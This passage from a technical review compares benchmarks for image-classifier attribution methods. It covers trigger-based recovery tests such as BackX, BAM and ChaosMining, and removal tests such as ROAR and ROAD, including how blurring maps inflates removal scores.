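1. Search for a pattern that makes the current network give the target label but barely overlaps with the planted trigger. Reject patterns that are too weak or more than twice the trigger's size.
2. Train the network to give the target label to images with the planted trigger, and the true label to clean images and to images with the new pattern.

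The second step minimises the sum of three errors:

L(clean image, true label) + λ₃ × L(image with trigger, target label) + λ₄ × L(image with new pattern, true label)

L measures how far the network's output is from the desired label, and the researchers set both weights, λ₃ and λ₄, to 1. They had first tried a penalty based on the distance between the new pattern and the trigger, but it failed on CIFAR-10, mostly because the searches produced patterns too weak or too similar to the trigger to be useful for training.

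The table compares ordinary trigger training with the min-max version, using one of the paper's three search methods:

| Measure | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, min-max | GTSRB, ordinary | GTSRB, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.7% | 78.3% | 97.6% | 93.9% |
| Planted trigger works | 97.4% | 93.7% | 94.5% | 90.2% |
| Effective patterns found in 1,000 searches | 1,000 | 63 | 1,000 | 428 |
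| Share of these that overlap with the trigger | 42% | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The strong results in the last two rows may be partly due to the search, which the researchers tuned for each network. Its penalty on large patterns was more than 1,000 times heavier for the min-max networks, and smaller patterns can overlap better with a small trigger. A 20-pixel pattern that contains the whole nine-pixel square scores 9/20 = 0.45, while a nine-pixel pattern can score 1. The heavier penalty may also explain part of the fall in the number of effective patterns.

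The new training made little difference to the ranking of attribution methods. On CIFAR-10, LIME, occlusion and feature ablation kept the top three places, Grad-CAM stayed last, and the others moved by no more than half a place on average. On traffic signs, no method moved by more than one place. Unplanted patterns may therefore have had little influence on the original ranking.

Min-max training may also fail to solve the more important problem, that a network can learn only part of the trigger. The search allows a pattern to share at most 5% of the trigger's area. Four of the square's nine pixels make up 44% of it, so the search excludes such a fragment and the network never learns to ignore it. The training makes the trigger more exclusive but does not make the network use all of it, so it does not fix the paper's own example of a network that has learned only part of the square.

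The loss of 13 percentage points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 matters more for recovery than for overlap. The paper argues that clean accuracy is unimportant because the evaluation uses only marked images, which is reasonable if the benchmark compares the attribution with the trigger's location. But a recovery test also measures whether the network recognises the restored photograph. At 78% accuracy, even perfect restoration would not recover the true label for about 22% of images, unless the benchmark excludes photographs that the network misclassified from the start.

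As a further check, ten people graded the attribution maps for ten traffic-sign images, and their average ranking matched the benchmark's exactly. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this supports the plausibility of the highly ranked maps rather than their faithfulness.

### Other sources of ground truth

Planted triggers are one of several ways to control what a network can use. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, make a more modest claim about the correct answer. Their benchmark, BAM, requires only that a feature matter more to one network than to another, not that its exact importance be known. (This Yang is not the one behind BackX.)

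They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of ten kinds of object appears in each of ten kinds of scene, for a total of 100,000 images. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene:

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
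| Object on grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Chance accuracy is 10%. The middle row is the most convincing because it uses the original scenes, so the pixels behind the object are exact, as in a recovery test. Without the object, the object network's accuracy falls to chance, while the scene network's rises slightly. The last row depends on a grey fill, which could have impaired the scene network for other reasons.

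An attribution method should therefore give the object more credit in the object network than in the scene network. Yang and Kim call the difference in average attribution the model contrast score. A method whose map does not depend on the network scores zero. The test avoids the redundancy problem because it does not require every pixel of the dog to matter. But it assumes that average scores from the two networks are comparable after each map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

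Another BAM test uses only the scene network and counts how often a method gives the pasted object less credit than the part of the scene it covers. This assumes that the covered pixels are more important, which the accuracy figures support only on average. If a dog covers a piece of blank wall, for example, neither may affect the network's output.

Yang and Kim also varied how many of the ten scene classes contained a dog, always including bamboo forests. A dog that appears in fewer classes is more informative about the scene, so it should be more important to the network. When dogs appeared in up to six classes, removing them lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. When they appeared in seven or more, removing them changed accuracy by at most 2 points. These results support distinguishing an important dog from an unimportant one, but not ranking importance on ten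 levels.

In BAM, even when dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, and so identified the class perfectly, the network still classified 78% of these forests correctly without the dogs. A network can therefore use other features even when a planted one is perfectly reliable. Training pushes a network more strongly to rely on a trigger than on BAM's dogs, because the rest of an image with a trigger indicates a different class, while the bamboo indicates the same class as the dog.

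*ChaosMining* (2024) controls which information is relevant instead of comparing networks. Its image tests paste a small CIFAR-10 photograph onto random noise or a picture of flowers, and the network has to classify the small photograph. Its numerical tests use a known formula to calculate the answer from a few features, then add 100 irrelevant features. The researchers know which features determine the answer, but they have to assume that the network has learned to use them.

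A planted trigger may not be the correct attribution, because the network may not have learned to use it. *ChaosMining* reports that attribution methods score better on networks that predict better, and two of its eight image architectures never did better than chance. An attribution map that highlights noise may describe such a network correctly. In the terms of Gevaert and colleagues, the reference answer is data-centric, and it fairly tests a model-centric attribution only when the network performs well.

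CLEVR-XAI makes a similar assumption, but a network could answer its questions from other evidence, such as the objects' shadows.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures the network's response instead. It builds images of birds from separate parts, so it can render the same bird without its beak, for example, and measure how much the output changes. The feature being tested is therefore a meaningful part of the bird rather than a planted trigger, and removing it leaves no grey patch. The method assumes that a bird without a beak is similar enough to the images the network was trained on. Redundancy remains a problem, since removing the beak may have no effect if the wings also identify the species.

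Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, reassign the labels and add a feature correlated with the new ones. Suppose researchers label every photograph by tossing a coin and add a mark to those that came up heads. Nothing in the original photographs can predict the toss, so a network that ignored the mark would be right about half the time on new images. A network that is right every time must be using the mark. This is stronger evidence than a trigger's success rate, because no other feature can help predict the label. Researchers still have to assume which parts of the mark the network uses, and a network trained to predict coin tosses is very different from the networks people deploy.

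### From planted marks to natural features

A trigger is usually compact, and researchers add it without regard to the rest of the image. The features of a real dog, such as ears, fur and a snout, are spread out and occur together. Each is evidence of a dog, but the network may respond more strongly to a combination of them than to any one. An attribution method might therefore find a trigger such as a white square easily but assign importance inaccurately among the parts of a dog.

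*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* defends trigger tests by comparing a trigger to a bird's head, a local region from which people can recognise the bird. The comparison holds for size and position, but a bird's head usually appears with wings and often with sky, and a network can learn to rely on any of these. The paper's better argument is that nobody can mark the correct attribution for complicated natural features, so simple marks, which networks also use as features, are a sensible place to start.

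Even among planted features, the best method depends on the setting. In *ChaosMining*, the plain gradient did better than the other methods in most tests, but feature ablation did better when the background was a picture of flowers and the small photograph was always in the centre. The paper suggests that removing whole patches works better when the background has meaningful structure. If changing the background can change which method does best, changing the feature from a white square to a dog could easily do so too.

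Planting a trigger may also change the network's internal processing. Yang and colleagues note that other researchers have found that hidden layers respond differently to marked and clean images, but leave the effect on attribution tests to future work. This could matter for methods such as Grad-CAM that use a hidden layer. A method might explain the network's response to the trigger accurately but explain its ordinary predictions less well.

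The best reply to these doubts is that a method should at least pass an easy test. Yang and Kim present BAM as a cheap check to run before expensive human studies. If a method highlights a pasted dog that the network doesn't need to classify the scene, we have good reason to distrust it on natural images, where nobody would notice the mistake. Passing the test is much weaker evidence for a method than failing is against it.

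A failure counts against a method only if the test is easy for that method and the reference answer is right. On a 224 by 224 image, each cell of a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map covers 16 by 16 pixels, so Grad-CAM could miss a tiny trigger and still locate a dog well. Low recall of the trigger's pixels is weak evidence against a method if the network needs only part of the trigger. The most damaging failure is to rank the dog's head above every pixel of a large trigger when explaining why the network answered "ship". Redundancy in the trigger does not justify this ranking, because the network classified the clean photograph, which contains the same head, as a dog.

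## What the two kinds of benchmark say about attribution methods

In the best-known removal benchmark, plain gradients do no better than randomly chosen pixels, while in BackX, a recovery benchmark, gradient-based methods often rank highest. Rankings also change a great deal within each family, for instance when researchers blur an attribution map before a removal test or move the trigger in a recovery test, so the difference does not necessarily reflect a conflict between removal and recovery.

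### Rankings from removal

Hooker and colleagues published the first large ROAR ranking. For plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, removing the highest-ranked pixels reduced the retrained networks' accuracy no more than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad did no better, although it needs many maps per image. Only two variants clearly beat random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores in each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the scores across the noisy maps.

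How the maps are combined matters so much because gradients change sign. Suppose one pixel scores 3, −3, 3 and −3 on four noisy copies of an image, and another scores 1 each time. SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, so it ranks the second pixel higher. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 9 and 0, so both rank the first pixel higher. Squaring also avoids the Sign issue that Cai and colleagues described.

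ROAR may barely separate two methods. In Rong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the SmoothGrad versions of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation stayed within 3 percentage points of each other with grey fill and retraining. With grey fill but no retraining, Integrated Gradients led by about 33 points once 90% of the pixels were removed. ROAD's fill cut that lead to 8 points, so most of it had depended on the grey fill.

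### Blurring a map improves its score

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a 2023 preprint revised for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, asks whether a better ROAR score means that a map contains more information about the model. Its argument uses the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let X be the image, A the attribution map, and Z the network together with the attribution method. If a filter turns A into a new map Ã without access to the image, the label or the network, then

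I(Z;Ã|X) ≤ I(Z;A|X)

A blurred map therefore reveals no more about the network than the original, but it can still get a better ROAR score, as a small example in the paper proves. An image has two pixels, X₁ and X₂, each black or white at random, and the label equals X₁. The attribution scores the pixels (2, 1) half the time and (1, 2) the other half, and ROAR paints the higher-scoring pixel black. A retrained classifier can then reach 75% accuracy at best, because the informative pixel is left intact half the time.

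The filter replaces both scores with their sum, then subtracts a tiny amount from the second. Every map becomes (3, just under 3) and no longer contains any information about the network. But ROAR now always removes the first pixel, so the best possible accuracy falls to 50%. The ROAR result improves because the filter happens to give the higher score to the pixel that determines the label.

The inequality does not mean that every such improvement is a fault. Reversing a map's ranking, so that the least important pixel comes first, preserves all its information about the network, yet the reversed map should fail any benchmark. An attribution method might also find the right region but add random noise to each pixel's score. Averaging neighbouring scores would then discard information but improve the ranking. The amount of information in a map therefore does not determine its accuracy, and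 the experiments have to show whether smoothness alone improves a map's ROAR score.

The researchers applied two filters, a Gaussian blur and a maximum filter that gives each pixel the highest score in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. They tested nine kinds of map with 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels removed, on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. This gives 81 comparisons per filter, each based on averages over five runs. The table counts how often the filter lowered accuracy, which improves the score:

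| Benchmark | Maximum filter | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Some of the differences were small, and the filters helped most on CUB-200. The 81 comparisons are also not independent, because they share data sets and attribution methods. But the nine maps include baselines that do not use the network, such as random scores or an edge detector. Blur failed to help in only three of the ROAD comparisons, so it must have helped each of these baselines in at least six of its nine comparisons. Since these baselines contain no signal about the network for blur to uncover, their improvement is the best evidence that the benchmarks reward smoothness itself.

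A second analysis compares the unfiltered maps by total variation, which measures how much a mask changes from pixel to pixel. Four separate masked pixels have 16 borders with unmasked neighbours, while four in a square block have eight. Methods whose masks had lower total variation got better ROAR scores. In a linear fit, total variation accounted for 82–85% of the differences in ROAR accuracy between methods on CIFAR-10, 90–95% on SVHN and 90–92% on CUB-200.

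Each of these close fits rests on only a handful of attribution methods, and the more accurate methods could also happen to be the smoother ones. The filter experiments are stronger evidence of cause because they change only the smoothness of a map. Both analyses mainly use squared scores, so the Sign issue is unlikely to explain their results. The results also suggest that smoother masks may have contributed to the early success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in ROAR.

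The researchers retrained the networks in the ROAD experiments too, although Rong and colleagues recommend using ROAD without retraining. In Rong and colleagues' own tests, ROAD ranked methods similarly with and without retraining, so a bias towards blur may well affect both versions, but the experiments do not establish this.

### Blur is not leakage

In ROAR, leakage raises the retrained network's accuracy, which makes the attribution look worse. Blur has the opposite effect because it makes the mask more compact. A more compact mask lowers accuracy, as the random rectangles did on the bird photographs, so the attribution looks better.

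The two-pixel example separates the two effects. The choice of mask is independent of the label before and after the filter, so the mask information is zero in both cases, but the filter still improves the score.

With real masks, the two faults may overlap. A Gaussian blur could remove the details of a mask's outline that reveal the class, so some of the lower accuracy might come from reduced leakage. Training a classifier on the masks alone, before and after blurring, would show how much. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* treats the two faults as separate and recommends publishing each method's total variation next to its ROAR score.

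Smoothing can also improve attributions, however. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) proposed a smoothing step that considerably improved some methods. Its successor, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), reports that smoothed Integrated Gradients performs well. The evaluation includes images with regions that cannot affect the output under test, so any importance assigned to those regions is wrong. Grad-CAM, whose maps are also smooth, highlighted a butterfly in one such region. A benchmark that rewards smoothness itself therefore cannot distinguish good smooth maps from bad ones.

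### Rankings from recovery

Lin and colleagues conclude that only one of their seven attribution methods can uncover the whole trigger. That method needs no access to the network's internals. Their results for VGG-16 are less clear-cut. The recovering rates in the table are averages over the three sizes of grey square. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens a Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a Guided Backpropagation map.

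| Attribution method | Trigger in the corner | Trigger at random positions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 78% | 83% |
| Feature ablation | 76% | 52% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 57% | 86% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 55% | 85% |
| Occlusion | 48% | 41% |
| Plain gradient | 47% | 88% |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 44% |

LIME does well in both columns. The plain gradient ranks sixth of seven when the trigger is in the corner and first when it moves around. The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.1, although the architecture, the seven methods and the metric are the same.

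With at most 100 test images per network, the top four methods in the right-hand column are too close to rank, but the plain gradient's jump from 47% to 88% is far too large to be explained by the small sample. One possible explanation is that a network trained with the trigger in a fixed corner learns to recognise a fragment of it. The gradient would mark that fragment, but restoring it might leave another fragment that still activates the trigger response. LIME and feature ablation change whole patches, so they are more likely to cover the rest of the trigger. The two columns also use different networks, so chance differences in training could have contributed.

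Changing the architecture matters as much. Grad-CAM, the weakest method overall on VGG-16, recovered every image on ResNet-50 when the corner trigger had sides of 20 or 40 pixels, while LIME recovered 97% and 68% respectively. The overlap scores suggest that Grad-CAM did so well there because it marked a region of roughly constant size that covered both triggers. Its IoU was 0.16, 0.59 and 0.74 for triggers with sides of 20, 40 and 60 pixels, close to the 0.15, 0.62 and 0.72 that a box of 51 by 51 pixels would score if it covered the two smaller triggers and sat inside the largest.

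Grad-CAM may therefore have drawn nearly the same box whatever the size of the trigger. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the image, and one bright cell with its blurred edges would produce a box of about that size. Grad-CAM located the trigger in the right corner but overstated its extent, and the recovering rate did not penalise it for including too much background.

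In the min-max study from the previous section, methods that change the input, such as LIME, likewise did better than Grad-CAM. In the first version of their paper, however, Yang and colleagues report that gradient-based methods often score best in BackX tests on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet. Integration-based methods such as Integrated Gradients are steadier, and class activation maps usually score lower.

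BackX leaves out LIME, SHAP and LRP. LIME did best or nearly best in both of the other trigger benchmarks. The strong results for gradients in BackX do not contradict this, because they show only that gradients did well against the methods included. Class activation maps did poorly in all three benchmarks, except for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50.

### Could blur explain the difference for coarse maps?

If a coarse map such as Grad-CAM does better under removal than under recovery, the blur effect is a plausible reason. When the trigger is 20 by 20 pixels and the mask is the same size, a compact mask shifted 10 pixels to one side covers half of the trigger. A speckled mask with 200 pixels scattered randomly over the trigger and 200 in the background also covers half, so both masks have a trigger recall of 0.5.

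Painting the two masks grey would have different effects. The compact mask removes a whole piece of the image, while the speckled one leaves neighbouring pixels from which a retrained network can infer much of what is missing. In recovery, the misplaced half of either mask changes nothing, because the background is already correct. The mask's shape matters only because it determines which part of the trigger remains, a solid strip in one case and a speckled square in the other. A coarse map would therefore lose most of its advantage in a recovery test, even if it located the important pixels exactly as well as before.

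This probably isn't the whole explanation. Lin and colleagues turn every map into a rectangle before restoring pixels, so no method in their test can gain from a more compact shape. Grad-CAM still came last or second to last on VGG-16. Its low resolution isn't enough to explain that result either, because its grid is finer on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM recovered every image with the two smaller triggers.

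Researchers could easily test the effect of blur itself by applying the Gaussian filter from the ROAR study to each map and running removal and recovery on the same network with a planted trigger. If the filter raised the removal scores and left recovery unchanged or worse, the bias would account for at least part of the difference. The ROAR results for Grad-CAM cannot replace this test, since filtering its maps gave inconclusive results, presumably because they were already smooth.

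### How the set-up changes BackX's results

Yang and colleagues write that even with a sound benchmark, an evaluation can be unreliable because of how researchers process the scores before ranking them or which output of the network the attribution explains.

The first includes the choice between signed and absolute scores. Suppose a trigger is a checkerboard of white and black pixels, and the network detects it by adding up the white pixels and subtracting the black ones. The gradient is then 1 at each white pixel, −1 at each black pixel and 0 in the background. If a mask of the trigger's size selects the pixels with the highest signed scores, it contains the white half of the trigger and an equal number of background pixels. Absolute scores rank every trigger pixel above the background, so trigger recall can rise from about 0.5 to 1 with no change in the attribution method.

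Integrated Gradients does not benefit in the same way. With a black baseline, it gives the white pixels a score of 1 and the black pixels a score of 0, because the black pixels equal the baseline. Taking absolute values leaves those zeros unchanged, but a mid-grey baseline would give the white and black pixels 0.5 each. Absolute values can also make an explanation worse. If the dog's head lowers the score for "ship", Integrated Gradients may give it a large negative score, and taking the absolute value would move the head to the top of an explanation for "ship". Applying one rule to every method can therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

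The second choice is between logits and probabilities. With only two classes, "ship" and "dog", the gradient of the ship probability p at a pixel is

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) × (∂s/∂x − ∂d/∂x)

where s and d are the two logits. A pixel with a gradient of 3 on both logits ranks above one with gradients of 2 on "ship" and −1 on "dog" if the attribution explains the ship logit. If it explains the probability, the first pixel scores zero and the second ranks higher. The logit attribution identifies what raises "ship", and the probability attribution identifies what favours "ship" over "dog".

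The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every pixel in one image, so it cannot change the ranking of pixels in a single gradient map. It can affect SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image. A copy with p = 0.5 gets a factor of 0.25, while one with p = 0.999 gets a factor of about 0.001, so the few copies in which the noise has almost removed the trigger's effect may dominate the map. Integrated Gradients similarly gets most of its score from the part of the path where the probability changes quickly, even if the logit keeps rising afterwards.

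In the first version of the BackX paper, the main text and the appendix differ on which output the integration-based methods explain. The steadiness of those methods could therefore be a property of integration, or it could depend on the output that Yang and colleagues used. Running the comparison with both outputs would show which.

### Why the rankings do not decide between the families

Metrics usually disagree, even within one family. Gevaert and colleagues compared many quality metrics on several image data sets and found that they appear to measure different properties of attribution maps. Results from one data set did not necessarily carry over to another. Blücher and colleagues moved Integrated Gradients from first place to last by changing only the fill, and the trigger's position also made a large difference in the VGG-16 results above.

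Lin and colleagues' IoU and recovering rate rank the seven methods in nearly the same order on VGG-16 when averaged over all the square triggers, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. The main difference is LIME, which is third on IoU and first on recovering rate. But both metrics use the same box around the same map, so errors in drawing the box would affect both.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) sensibly adds a further benchmark to insertion and deletion because of leakage. Using several tests would make it easier to spot a method that wins only under one fill or one order of removal. But the paper evaluates a new attribution method, and a win on all its tests would support that method without establishing which test is the most accurate.

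No published study appears to run ROAR or ROAD and a trigger-based recovery test on the same networks, images and attribution maps. Comparing rankings from separate papers is a poor substitute. Rong and colleagues and Lin and colleagues have only plain Guided Backpropagation in common, which is too little overlap to tell whether their rankings agree. All eight methods that Rong and colleagues ranked are versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, while Lin and colleagues did not test Integrated Gradients and used only the plain version of Guided Backpropagation.

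Gradient methods appear in more of the studies, with good and bad results in both kinds of benchmark. Among removal tests, plain gradients did badly in ROAR and in Cai and colleagues' benchmark but were among the top methods in GOAR, which grew out of ROAR. Among recovery tests, gradient-based methods often lead in BackX, while the plain gradient came close to last on VGG-16 when the trigger was in the corner. The tests also differ in which networks they use, how they process the scores and which other methods they compare. Most importantly, removal tests usually explain predictions based on natural features, while recovery tests explain predictions based on a trigger, so the ROAR and BackX results for gradients could both be correct.

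Running both kinds of benchmark in one study would remove most of these differences, but the study would need networks with planted triggers. If removal and recovery then ranked the methods differently, the known trigger would help researchers find out which test was wrong. If the rankings agreed, that would support using removal on planted features, but it would not show whether removal also works for natural ones.
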